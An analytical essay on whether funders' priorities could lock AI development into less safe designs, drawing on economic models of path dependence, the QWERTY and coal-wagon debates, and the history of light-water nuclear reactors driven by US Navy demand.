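# Could Funders' Demands Lock AI into Less Safe Designs?

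## The argument and its five links

Technological lock-in is a state in which one design stays dominant because no single actor would gain enough from switching to make it worthwhile. It is one possible result of path dependence, where the outcome of a competition depends partly on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options. The standard example is the light-water nuclear reactor. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Robin Cowan (1990) treats the design as inferior to its rivals and traces its dominance largely to the US Navy's early adoption of it.

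Something similar could happen in artificial intelligence. AI designs improve as companies build them, sell them and learn from their use, so an approach that leads early can extend its lead. Which approach leads early may depend on funder demand, meaning what those who pay for AI (armed forces, investors, customers) require of it. If funders pay for speed and performance, while much of the damage from unsafe systems falls on people who had no part in choosing them, money and talent could flow to designs that are hard to understand or to keep within limits. By the time the drawbacks became clear, the safer designs would be years behind, and no company or government would gain enough from developing them to do so alone.

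That worry is a chain of five claims:

1. AI designs gain from use, so early leads grow.
2. Funders' demands decide who leads early.
3. Those demands put speed and performance above safety.
4. Safer designs exist that could have competed.
5. Switching later is too costly, or comes too late.

Any of these links can fail. If early leads do not grow, a better design can catch up on merit. If something other than funding determines which design leads, lock-in may still happen, but different buyers would not have prevented it. Funders might also care about safety more than the argument assumes, since an army has reason to want weapons that do what their operators intend. If no safer design could have competed, the early push did no harm, and if switching turns out to be cheap, the damage is temporary. Someone who gives each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give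 all five together about a 33 percent chance.

A leading developer's safety plan supports the claims about growing leads and costly switching. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which covers AI as capable as highly skilled people, assumes that today's way of building AI will stay dominant. Its reasons amount to a description of lock-in. Developers have invested in infrastructure that suits current methods and would risk losing that investment if they switched. Universities and companies have trained a workforce in those methods. Research on an unproven alternative is riskier and takes longer to produce returns. The plan notes, however, that continued growth in computing bills would increase the reward for finding a cheaper approach.

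It is much harder to test whether safer designs could have competed. DeepMind's plan reports no alternative, even at an early stage, that comes near the current approach. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of the companies' safety papers, found only two on approaches that might be fundamentally safer than deep learning, the method behind almost all current AI, which trains many-layered networks on examples. There could be so few papers because lock-in kept resources from a promising field, or because the field held little promise. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, conclude that the only way to find out whether the alternatives are better is to put similar time and energy into them.

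On funders' priorities, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race has helped technology companies speed up military adoption of AI, with lower safety thresholds as a result. This supports the third claim only in part, because a lower threshold lets a riskier system into service whatever its design, while the lock-in argument requires a demand that favours one design over another.

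### How developers build a leading system

The leading companies publish little about their methods. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture and training methods of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that public knowledge of how developers make the most advanced models is limited. The outline below therefore relies on general descriptions and on open projects such as *K2-Horizon* (2026), a set of six language models whose developers describe the whole process from first training to deployment.

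Most leading systems start from a transformer, a type of neural network. A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Transformers are distinguished by attention, a calculation of how much each part of the input matters for interpreting the others. In pre-training, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, split into small pieces called tokens, and have it predict each next token. The network assigns some probability p to the token that comes next in the text, and training adjusts the weights to reduce −log p, a penalty that is near zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers do not specify how the network should make its predictions; it develops a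 method during training, and that method is stored in the weights, where people cannot simply read it.

The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, some procedure scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from human ratings or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with the known one or running the code. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers trained separate specialists in areas such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning, then merged their weights into one model. An automatic check rewards a correct result however the model reached it, which is partly why the method is powerful but is also part of the safety problem.

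Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of language models, credits OpenAI's o1 model of December 2024 with showing that longer, trained reasoning could improve performance in mathematics and coding. This written reasoning, called chain of thought, requires extra computation each time someone uses the model. People can read it, although it may not be a complete record of what happened inside the network.

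The last step turns the model into an agent. Developers use software known as scaffolding to connect it to tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. The model receives a goal and requests an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page advertises long runs of this kind, as well as reports that could take a week of effort. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, evaluations of flagship models had shifted from question answering to long, economically valuable tasks by mid-2026.

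### Three levels of lock-in

An AI paradigm is a broad way of building AI systems, including the architecture, the training method and the form in which people use the system. Lock-in could occur at any one of these levels without occurring at the others.

The transformer is the obvious candidate for lock-in at the level of architecture. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, notes that a prevalent architecture influences industry standards, educational programmes and research priorities. A new kind of network might struggle to catch on even if it were easier to understand, because engineers' skills, software and chips would all suit the old kind better.

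Training methods, such as reinforcement learning on results, could become fixed while architectures change. A company that has built thousands of automatically scored tasks can use them to train almost any network, so a successor to the transformer might be trained the same way, with the same tendency to reward results however the model reaches them. Replacing the training method would mean giving up the scored tasks, or at least much of their value.

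A way of using AI becomes harder to change as organisations adapt to it. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that wide use of particular agent and platform architectures gives organisations a reason to fit their processes and skills to those systems. For example, a software company that has reorganised around agents that work unattended could go back to having a model, perhaps even the same one, only suggest changes for an engineer to approve. The difficulty would be mostly organisational, because the company would need to rehire reviewers and accept slower work.

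The levels affect one another. The K2-Horizon developers introduced records of agents at work as early as the stage that teaches a model to handle longer texts, well before the final round of training. Demand for a form of use had already influenced how they made the model.

Fishman and Hancox-Li call the cost of leaving neural networks extremely high, yet their own history of the field includes two large switches within a decade. Around 2015, deep learning pushed other methods to the margins of research on images and language, and transformers then displaced the older networks in both areas. These switches are evidence against the claim that switching costs too much, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Both new methods won on measured performance, and both reduced people's role in choosing which features of the data a program should use, a role that had made systems easier to understand.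 Researchers who switch for a better score might not switch for a safer design that scores slightly worse.

DeepMind's report that the current paradigm has no serious alternatives also needs careful reading, because the company defines that paradigm very broadly, as large-scale computing and data, learning and search, and better algorithms to exploit them. Its two examples of real alternatives are systems that hardly learn at all and computer emulations of human minds. Under this definition, a neural network with readable internal parts or an agent with strict built-in limits would still belong to the current paradigm. So even if the paradigm as a whole has no rival, a safer architecture, training method or form of use within it might be able to compete.

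### The meaning of "less safe"

In this argument, a design is less safe if it makes a system harder to understand, predict, limit or correct, even if the system causes no harm. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes AI safety as the effort to ensure that a deployed system works as its designer intended and does its task without harming people. A hard-to-understand system might meet that standard for years, but its operators would have less warning if it were about to fail, and perhaps fewer ways to step in.

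A system can have some of the four properties without the others. A modern chess program may contain a neural network that nobody can follow, but it is very easy to limit because it can only choose chess moves. A general agent that explains its plan in plain English is fairly easy to understand but hard to limit. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study it but leaves the developer unable to recall or repair the copies. Researchers divide the work in a similar way. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists interpretability, the study of a model's internal mechanisms, separately from control, which constrains harmful behaviour, and from alignment, which concerns a system's objectives.

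Anthropic's release of one model in two forms shows that a developer can change one property of a model on its own. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the Fable version has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. These safeguards limit what users can get from the model but do not make its internal workings easier to understand.

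So the claim that funders favour less safe designs is incomplete unless it says which safety property those designs lack. An armed force might insist on predictable behaviour but fund no work on understanding the system, while a business customer might want a record of every action but also want the agent to have access to everything. The stakes also vary with the kind of system. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques* cites a proposal to describe a system's safety problems by its generality, its capability and the degree of control over it. An opaque chess program and an opaque general agent differ greatly in generality.

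### Where the question came from

Writers on AI also use "lock-in" for at least two problems that don't involve a choice between designs. In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Lee and colleagues use the term for people's growing dependence on AI and the loss of skill that follows. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses it for some feature of the world, typically a bad one, staying fixed for centuries or longer.

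Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) raised the question about designs in *A narrowing of AI research?*. They used the reactor case to introduce a study of whether AI research was becoming less varied. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argued that early choices of architecture, training and platform have lasting effects on later systems, including the risks they pose.

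The question also came up on an online forum for AI alignment research. The author who opened the discussion wanted cases where a fairly small group of far-sighted people could have changed the choice, and where the effects lasted for decades. The discussion produced two candidates, both of which the author called weak. The first was the dominance of the programming language Python over languages such as OCaml, whose stricter checks catch certain errors before a program runs. That choice was probably past changing, and the author doubted that it mattered much for catastrophic risk anyway. The second was the habit of writing down an AI system's reward in advance. The author thought it was probably safer to have the system learn the reward from human examples or judgements. Textbooks and software might entrench the habit, but the author expected researchers to drop it if a leading laboratory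 clearly showed that another method worked better.

Developers have since moved both away from rewards specified in advance and back toward them. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that preceded ChatGPT, used human feedback, which is close to one of the alternatives the author had preferred. For mathematics and code, developers then adopted automatic checks, which are again rewards that people specify in advance. These moves suggest that the field can still change its methods. Another participant went further and thought that AI research would probably have converged on something like today's deep learning in any case. If so, funders may have affected how soon that approach arrived, but different demands would not have led to a different approach.

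## How an inferior technology can win

Whether AI research would have arrived at deep learning no matter who funded it depends partly on what happens to a technology as people use it. The economist Brian Arthur analyzed the general case in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Each side becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it, so once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it. A small event, such as a dog running into the road, could decide which side they all end up using.

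Economists generally believed that markets choose the best technology. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page credits Arthur with making that conclusion conditional. It can fail under increasing returns, when a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

### Arthur's model

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, choose whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half of them are of type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are of type S, who naturally prefer B. They arrive in random order. What each technology is worth to an adopter is a fixed part plus a gain for every earlier adoption:

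| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| Type S | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adoptions, and r and s are the gains per adoption. These gains come mostly from experience, as when aircraft makers learn from planes already in service.

Let d = n_A − n_B be A's lead. An S adopter gives up the natural favourite, B, when a_S + s·n_A is greater than b_S + s·n_B, which rearranges to

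d > (b_S − a_S)/s.

In the same way, an R adopter gives up A for B when B's lead, −d, is greater than (a_R − b_R)/r. While the lead stays between these two thresholds, all adopters choose their own favourite, so the lead goes up or down by one with equal probability. Once it crosses a threshold, both types choose the leader, so the lead keeps growing and the other technology never gets another adopter. Arthur showed that with an unlimited supply of adopters, the lead is certain to cross one of the thresholds eventually.

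None of this happens if r and s are zero or negative. With zero gains, R adopters always take A and S adopters always take B, and the market splits evenly. With negative gains, a technology that gets ahead becomes less attractive, which brings the shares back together. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. In these cases the effects of early accidents fade, and an observer who knew everyone's preferences could predict the final shares.

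### A worked example

Suppose R values A at 10 and B at 8, S values A at 7 and B at 10, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. S prefers B by 3, so S switches to A once A leads by more than 30 adoptions. R prefers A by 2, so R switches to B once B leads by more than 20. If everyone ends up with the same technology, it should be B, because the average adopter values B at 9 and A at 8.5.

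The lead moves in whole steps, so A has won when it is 31 ahead and lost when it is 21 behind. Let p(d) be A's chance of winning from a lead of d. The next adopter is equally likely to raise or lower the lead, so p(d) is the average of p(d − 1) and p(d + 1). That makes p a straight line, rising from 0 at d = −21 to 1 at d = 31:

p(d) = (d + 21)/52.

From an even start, A wins with probability 21/52, or about 40 percent. Nobody has made a mistake, since each adopter knew what both technologies were worth to them and chose the one worth more.

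Suppose a funder, for its own reasons, buys 20 units of A before anyone else arrives. A's chance of locking in rises to 41/52, about 79 percent. The purchase is small compared with the 651 adoptions (21 × 31) it takes on average, from an even start, before either technology locks in.

The effect of a head start depends on how much each adoption adds. If each one added only 0.01, the thresholds would be ten times further away, and buying 20 units would raise A's chance from 40 percent to 44 percent. If each one added 0.2, S would switch at any lead above 15, so after the purchase everyone would choose A. The gains also have to continue long enough. If they stopped after 15 adoptions, at a total of 1.5, they could never outweigh R's preference of 2 or S's preference of 3, and the two technologies would share the market.

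The mix of adopters matters even more. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical restatement, extends the model to cases where one type is more common than the other. Keeping the other numbers as they were gives these results:

| Share of type R | Average value of A | Average value of B | A's chance from an even start | A's chance after the funder buys 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
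| 45% | 8.35 | 9.10 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 50% | 8.50 | 9.00 | 40% | 79% |
| 55% | 8.65 | 8.90 | 98.5% | over 99.9% |

B is better on average in every row. If the market leans slightly towards B, A almost never wins from an even start and has only a small chance even with the funder's purchase. A nearly always wins without that purchase if the market leans slightly towards A. So a funder that keeps buying, or that changes what most other buyers want, has far more influence than one that places a single early order. For AI, evidence of steady demand from armed forces and companies should therefore count for more than the history of any one contract.

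The model leaves out people who are affected by a technology but don't choose it. Suppose each unit of A does damage worth 1 to outsiders. Counting this harm, the average value of A falls from 8.5 to 7.5, well below B's 9. But whether the harm is 1 or 50, R still values A at 10 and S still values it at 7, so the thresholds don't change and A still wins 40 percent of the time, or 79 percent with the funder's purchase.

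If adopters had to pay for the damage, R adopters would value A at 9 and S adopters would value it at 6. The thresholds would move to 40 and 10, and A's chance of winning would fall to 21 percent if the two technologies started even and to 60 percent after the purchase. But the charge has to come early, because once A is 131 ahead, even S adopters prefer it by 10.1, and a charge of 1 would not change their choice. Arthur makes a similar point about subsidies, that a small one cannot revive the excluded technology, while a large enough one drives out the dominant technology instead of restoring a balance.

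### A good technology with a bad start

In Arthur's model, adopters know what each technology is worth to them, but people can often find out only by trying it. Robin Cowan, who wrote the study of nuclear reactors, modelled this problem in a 1991 article, *Tortoises and Hares*. It is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and has to decide how often to try the others to learn about them, instead of playing the one that looks best so far.

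In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, who criticised the literature on lock-in, describe two effects in Cowan's model. Each trial of a technology improves it and reduces the uncertainty about how good it is, so a technology that nobody tries gets neither benefit.

Uncertainty alone can lead users to settle on the worse technology. In a simple example, an established method, A, works 45 percent of the time. B is new, and everyone thinks it equally likely to work 70 percent or 30 percent of the time. B's expected success rate is therefore 50 percent, so the first user tries it. If the trial fails, the probability that B works 70 percent of the time falls from 50 to 30 percent, and its expected success rate falls to 42 percent. The next user, who only wants the best odds for himself, goes back to A. So does everyone after him, because nobody is producing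 new evidence about B.

Users abandon a good B once its failures outnumber its successes, which can happen at the first trial or later. The probability that this ever happens is x. The first trial fails with probability 0.3. If it succeeds, later failures must exceed later successes by two, which happens with probability x². So x = 0.3 + 0.7x², and the relevant solution is x = 3/7. Users therefore abandon the better technology about 43 percent of the time and settle for one that works 45 percent of the time instead of 70 percent.

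A planner who cared about all later users would be more patient. After that first failure, another trial of B is only three percentage points less likely to succeed than a trial of A, and there is a 30 percent chance that B is the good kind, which would be 25 points better than A for everyone who came later. Even a patient planner would give up after enough failures, so some good technologies would still be lost.

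A safer AI design could also start badly because early trials may measure the wrong thing. A programming test records how many problems a system solves, but not whether people can understand how the system works or stop it. A design that is better in those respects would look like a failure.

### Why doesn't someone profit from fixing it?

Liebowitz and Margolis object that Arthur's adopters are unusually passive. In real markets people look ahead, and companies own technologies and promote them.

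They make the argument with another of Arthur's examples, in which all adopters are alike. *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the debate, gives the numbers. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 but gains 3. Each newcomer compares 10 or more with 4 and picks A, although B would have overtaken it after 30 adoptions. If a company owned B, it could make B as attractive as A by paying the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each, a total of 90. If B reached 100 adoptions, the company could collect up to 840 from the later adopters by charging them the difference between B's value and the 10 they would get from A. For A to win anyway, someone must know that B is better, but nobody must manage to make money from knowing it. Liebowitz and Margolis consider this combination of conditions very restrictive.

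This is a good reply when the better technology benefits its buyers, but a poor one when the benefit is avoiding harm to other people, because the owner of the safer technology cannot charge those people for it. The reply also assumes that somebody owns the technology. A company can own a video format, but it would struggle to own a broad way of building AI, since rivals can copy a published method.

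To sort out what different writers are claiming, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which they illustrate with the competition between two formats for home video, Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS:

- First-degree path dependence means that early events affected the outcome but did no harm. If the two formats were equally good, chance could have picked VHS and nobody would have lost anything.
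- Second-degree path dependence means that people regret the outcome but could not have known better. Betamax might have turned out to be superior years after buyers made a reasonable choice of VHS.
- Third-degree path dependence means that people could have recognised and reached a better outcome, at a cost worth paying, and did not. An example would be most buyers preferring Betamax at the start but choosing VHS because they did not know that others agreed with them.

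Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only third-degree path dependence is a market failure, that it should be rare, and that nobody had documented a convincing case. They accept that Cowan's model describes such a failure in principle, because a planner who valued experiments properly could do better than users choosing separately.

Paul David, the economic historian whose work they were criticising, rejected the scheme in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997) as of limited use for studying history and misleading for policy. Puffert thinks it has some value for deciding what a government should do, but points out that the cases in dispute usually involve people who could not foresee the consequences. An outcome can be very costly even if nobody at the time could have known how to avoid it.

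For AI, the distinction depends mostly on when evidence becomes available. If nobody can yet tell whether a safer design would work, a bad choice would be second-degree, and the sensible response is to pay for more experiments. If companies ignore existing evidence because the harm falls on others, the case is third-degree, provided that a remedy exists and costs less than the harm.

### The QWERTY dispute

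The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the layout owed its success to its early history. As Puffert summarises the argument, the inventors arranged the keys partly to prevent jamming in a type of machine that soon disappeared. Typing schools and manuals then happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. By the time August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, QWERTY was too well established to displace. David cited US Navy experiments from the Second World War in which retraining a typist on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

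*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak keyboard. Their criticism of the Navy's study in *Typing Errors* (1996), a version for general readers in Reason, is hard to answer. The Navy reported that 14 typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent, while another 18 given extra training on QWERTY gained only 28 percent. But the study compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, whereas for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which counted some of the early progress as part of the starting level. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY gain by almost half. According to Earle Strong, a professor who later ran his own test, Dvorak himself was in charge of the Navy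 experiment and also owned the patent.

Strong's test, for the US government's General Services Administration, had the opposite result. Ten typists practiced on the new keyboard for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

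His experiment tested whether an employer should retrain people who can already type. It is much weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should have learned in 1890, before there was anything to switch from. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis also left David's main mechanism largely unchallenged. They argued that typewriter makers could have trained typists on rival keyboards, but did not claim that the makers did so while QWERTY was taking over. Puffert cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives, and agrees that switching still would not be worthwhile. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, is more favourable, describing QWERTY and its national variants as highly efficient solutions to their users' needs.

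QWERTY may well owe its position to history, but it is a weak example of a costly mistake. A much better one is Britain's coal wagons, which remained small and antiquated until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports research by the historian Peter Scott, who estimated that modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent and earned society a return of about 24 percent on the investment. The railways could not collect that return because the mines owned many of the wagons, regulation required the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and most of the savings would come only after a large share of the old wagons had gone. The change came after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines. Scott did not ask whether the benefits would have justified reforming the rules sooner, so even this case may not meet the strict definition of third-degree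 path dependence. It does show a large loss continuing for decades because the people who could act would not have received enough of the gain.

### Telling lock-in from a deserved win

A dominant technology looks much the same whether it won on merit or through an early accident. Arthur warned against explaining success by superiority, because under increasing returns a technology may have become superior only because people used it. The opposite mistake, assuming that any promising technology that lost was locked out, is just as easy to make. Distinguishing merit from accident requires evidence that would look different in each case.

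The same technologies sometimes compete in several separate markets. Those markets should settle on the same technology if merit decides the winner, but often on different ones if early events do. Railway gauges, the widths between the rails, fit the second pattern. The most common gauge comes from the mining tramway where the engineer George Stephenson got his early experience, and his rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway had proposed a wider one. Later lines nearly always copied the lines they connected to. Puffert notes that Australia and Argentina still have three regional gauges each, and that many engineers would choose a wider gauge than Stephenson's today if they could start again.

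Video recorders fit the first pattern better. Sony's Betamax had a near-monopoly in the American market for almost two years before VHS machines arrived in 1977 with a longer recording time. VHS was outselling Betamax within months and went on to win in Europe and Japan as well. Liebowitz and Margolis take this as evidence that buyers overturned an early lead to get the product they preferred. Feedback also played some part, since manufacturers and distributors joined VHS partly because they saw others joining.

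A direct comparison of two technologies has to account for one having had more development. Strong did this with typists by giving both groups further training. For machines or software, we can compare how much each design improves with the same additional money and effort. If the neglected design catches up quickly, its earlier weakness was at least partly a result of neglect. The leader is probably the better design if the other stalls well below it despite serious work.

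Computer users can change their keyboard layout almost for free, yet few have moved to Dvorak. Reason presents this as evidence against Dvorak, but the evidence is limited because users still have to relearn how to type. The coal wagons provide better evidence. The old wagons disappeared once the government removed the divided ownership that had made replacing them unprofitable, which suggests that divided ownership had kept them in service.

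Some claims of lock-in are almost impossible to check. Arthur suggested that electric cars might have been the better choice around 1900, because a century of work on batteries would have made them far better. Liebowitz and Margolis call this hypothetical path dependence and object that nobody can refute a claim about what people would have learned from research they never did. The case for the losing reactor designs faces the same objection. So does a broader claim by Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, that science as a whole is stuck with inferior frameworks. One of his examples is the standard equations of fluid flow, which he thinks may partly explain why turbulence is so hard to understand. He points to methods that simulate discrete particles and often handle complicated flows more naturally. But researchers already use those methods alongside the equations,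 which looks more like two technologies sharing a market than one shutting out the other.

AI has rarely developed independently in different places, because developers in different countries read the same papers and hire from the same research community. A more practical test of lock-in is to build a safer design and a standard one at several increasing budgets, with capable people trying to make each succeed, and to measure both safety and performance. If the performance gap shrank as the budgets grew, that would support the lock-in argument, especially if companies still declined to invest in the safer design. If the gap stayed wide, that would suggest the standard design won because it performs better. It could still be the worse choice for society if its harm to outsiders outweighed the benefit of its better performance.

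## How a naval requirement shaped civilian nuclear power

The US government tried something close to that comparison with nuclear reactors in the 1950s and 1960s. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency responsible for nuclear technology, paid for experiments with many designs, and light-water reactors did best. But by then the US Navy had spent years developing light-water reactors for its submarines. The trials did not settle whether light water was the better design or only the more developed one, and people still disagree.

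### The main types of reactor

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms and keep the reaction going. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that splits easily, and slow neutrons are much more likely to split it than fast ones. Most reactors therefore contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (Touran, 2020) puts a neutron's speed at about 10,000 miles a second when it leaves the atom and a few miles a second after the moderator has slowed it. Reactors also need a coolant, a fluid that carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine.

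| Type | Moderator | Coolant | Early civilian users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | The same water | United States |
| Heavy water | Water containing a heavier form of hydrogen | Usually heavy water | Canada |
| Gas-graphite | Graphite, a form of carbon | Usually carbon dioxide | Britain, France |

"Light water" is the industry's name for ordinary water. It absorbs some of the neutrons it is supposed to slow, so a light-water reactor needs enriched uranium, which has a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium. Enrichment plants are very expensive, but the United States had already built them for its nuclear weapons. Heavy water and graphite absorb fewer neutrons, so the other countries could start with natural uranium.

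Light-water reactors come in two versions. A pressurised-water reactor keeps its water at too high a pressure to boil and uses it to heat a second circuit, where steam forms. A boiling-water reactor makes steam in the core, which requires less equipment but sends slightly radioactive steam through the turbine.

### A reactor for a submarine

According to Cowan, engineers believed that about 100 types of reactor were feasible in 1955, when the United Nations held its first conference on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. By the second conference, in 1958, they were seriously considering only 12, as Di Nucci (2019) reports in *From Military to Early Civilian Applications*. The US Navy had committed to a type of reactor before the first conference.

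Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, wanted a working submarine quickly because he believed whoever developed nuclear engines first would rule the seas. His reactor had to fit inside a hull and run reliably for long periods, but it did not have to produce cheap electricity. Alvin Weinberg and his colleagues at Oak Ridge, a government laboratory in Tennessee, suggested a pressurised-water reactor. Neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so the core could be small, and naval engineers already knew how to handle water systems. A power station on land has plenty of room, so it benefits much less from a small core.

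Rickover developed two reactors in parallel, one cooled by water and the other by liquid sodium. Touran writes that Rickover at first preferred the sodium reactor because it was efficient and had silent pumps. He built a full-size prototype of the water reactor in Idaho without first making the cheaper pilot model that Weinberg wanted, while a shipyard in Connecticut built the submarine. The prototype reached full power in May 1953, and the submarine, Nautilus, sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. The sodium reactor went into a second submarine, Seawolf, where it leaked. Repairs were difficult because sodium reacts violently with water and becomes highly radioactive inside a reactor. The Navy eventually replaced that reactor with a pressurised-water one.

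So light water beat sodium on merit, at least for powering submarines. The Soviet Union, which developed its reactors independently, also concentrated on pressurised water for its submarines.

The naval programme produced much that power stations could use, including leakproof pumps, valves, methods of welding thick steel pipes and data on how radiation affects materials. It also trained the two companies that would dominate the civilian market. Westinghouse built the reactor for Nautilus, and General Electric built the one for Seawolf. The Seawolf reactor was unsuccessful, but Di Nucci notes that General Electric still gained the experience it needed to sell light-water reactors. The Navy kept ordering submarines, and by 1962 it had 26 nuclear ones in service and another 30 under construction. This makes it much more like the persistent buyer in Arthur's model than the funder who places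 one early order.

Other military programmes favoured other designs. Wartime reactors that made plutonium for bombs used graphite, and Britain's first nuclear power station, Calder Hall, produced both plutonium and electricity. The US Air Force wanted a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for months. Its programme lasted more than ten years, cost about $1 billion and never produced a usable aircraft, but it produced the molten-salt reactor, which runs on uranium dissolved in hot liquid salt. Many people now regard that design as the safer alternative that light-water reactors kept from being widely adopted. Which AI designs benefit from military funding will therefore depend on what the armed forces want the systems to do.

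### From an aircraft carrier to a power station

Rickover was also working on a larger pressurised-water reactor for an aircraft carrier. When the Eisenhower administration cut off the project's funding in 1953, he proposed turning the reactor into a civilian power station. Cowan describes this as a fallback that would teach Rickover things he could use if the Navy revived the carrier project. The AEC's civilian reactor staff wanted to do more research before building anything on that scale, but their superiors overruled them. The plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

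The argument for speed was political. In 1953, the chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee warned that America's relations with every other country could suffer if the Soviet Union built a peaceful nuclear power station while the United States was still concentrating on weapons (quoted in IEER, 1999). A demonstration plant that worked soon would address that concern, even if a different design would have made cheaper electricity ten years later. Light water was the obvious choice because the Navy had already done much of the work on it.

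The AEC continued to develop the other designs. Its five-year plan of 1954 included Shippingport and four experimental reactors: a boiling-water reactor, a graphite reactor cooled by sodium, a reactor with liquid fuel, and a breeder, which makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes. But only Shippingport was a full power station. It ran successfully, although it cost about ten times as much to build as an equivalent coal, oil or gas plant. Utilities could see from Shippingport that light-water reactors worked, but not that they would be cheap.

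### How light water won the market

American policy helped light-water reactors spread to Europe. France had developed its own gas-graphite reactor and hoped that Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, would get other countries to adopt it. The US government offered subsidies for reactors in Europe, but only for types that the United States had tested. Cowan points out that this considerably helped Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries. He also describes how American utilities took Europe's interest in light water as a sign that the technology was good, and Europeans then drew the same conclusion from the rush of American orders.

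In the United States, Congress's atomic energy committee set aside $20 million in 1962 for large light-water plants. In 1963, General Electric offered to build a complete power station at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price. Under such "turnkey" contracts, the manufacturer paid for any cost overruns. General Electric promised electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour (a mill is a tenth of a cent), 60 percent less than the AEC had estimated the year before. Weinberg responded to the sale by declaring, "Economic nuclear power is here!"

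*Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Department of Energy, found that General Electric and Westinghouse both lost significant sums on their turnkey plants. But the contracts drew utilities into nuclear power. By Cowan's count, American utilities ordered 13 nuclear stations between 1962 and 1965. The manufacturers stopped offering turnkey terms in mid-1966, and utilities ordered another 44 plants over the next year and a half at their own risk.

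Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a superior technology to make this kind of investment. But the companies that could afford it were wealthy ones with naval experience, and they spent the money promoting the design that was already ahead. Smaller manufacturers could not match their prices. Private investment increased the leader's advantage here, though it can rescue a neglected technology in other cases.

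Utilities were buying light-water reactors with very little operating experience to go on. In 1968 the largest one that had run for at least a year had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the reactors utilities ordered that year averaged 926 megawatts. By the time the first full-scale commercial plants were running, utilities had ordered about 70,000 megawatts of capacity.

The plants also did not get steadily cheaper with experience, as they would have under the usual account of increasing returns. Cowan cites an estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent and completing a second cut it by another 4 percent. These savings were small and shrank quickly, and other cost increases outweighed them. Gillespie and colleagues report that American plants finished after 1985 cost on average more than three times as much as earlier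 ones. Larger and more complicated designs, new safety rules and construction delays all seem to have contributed.

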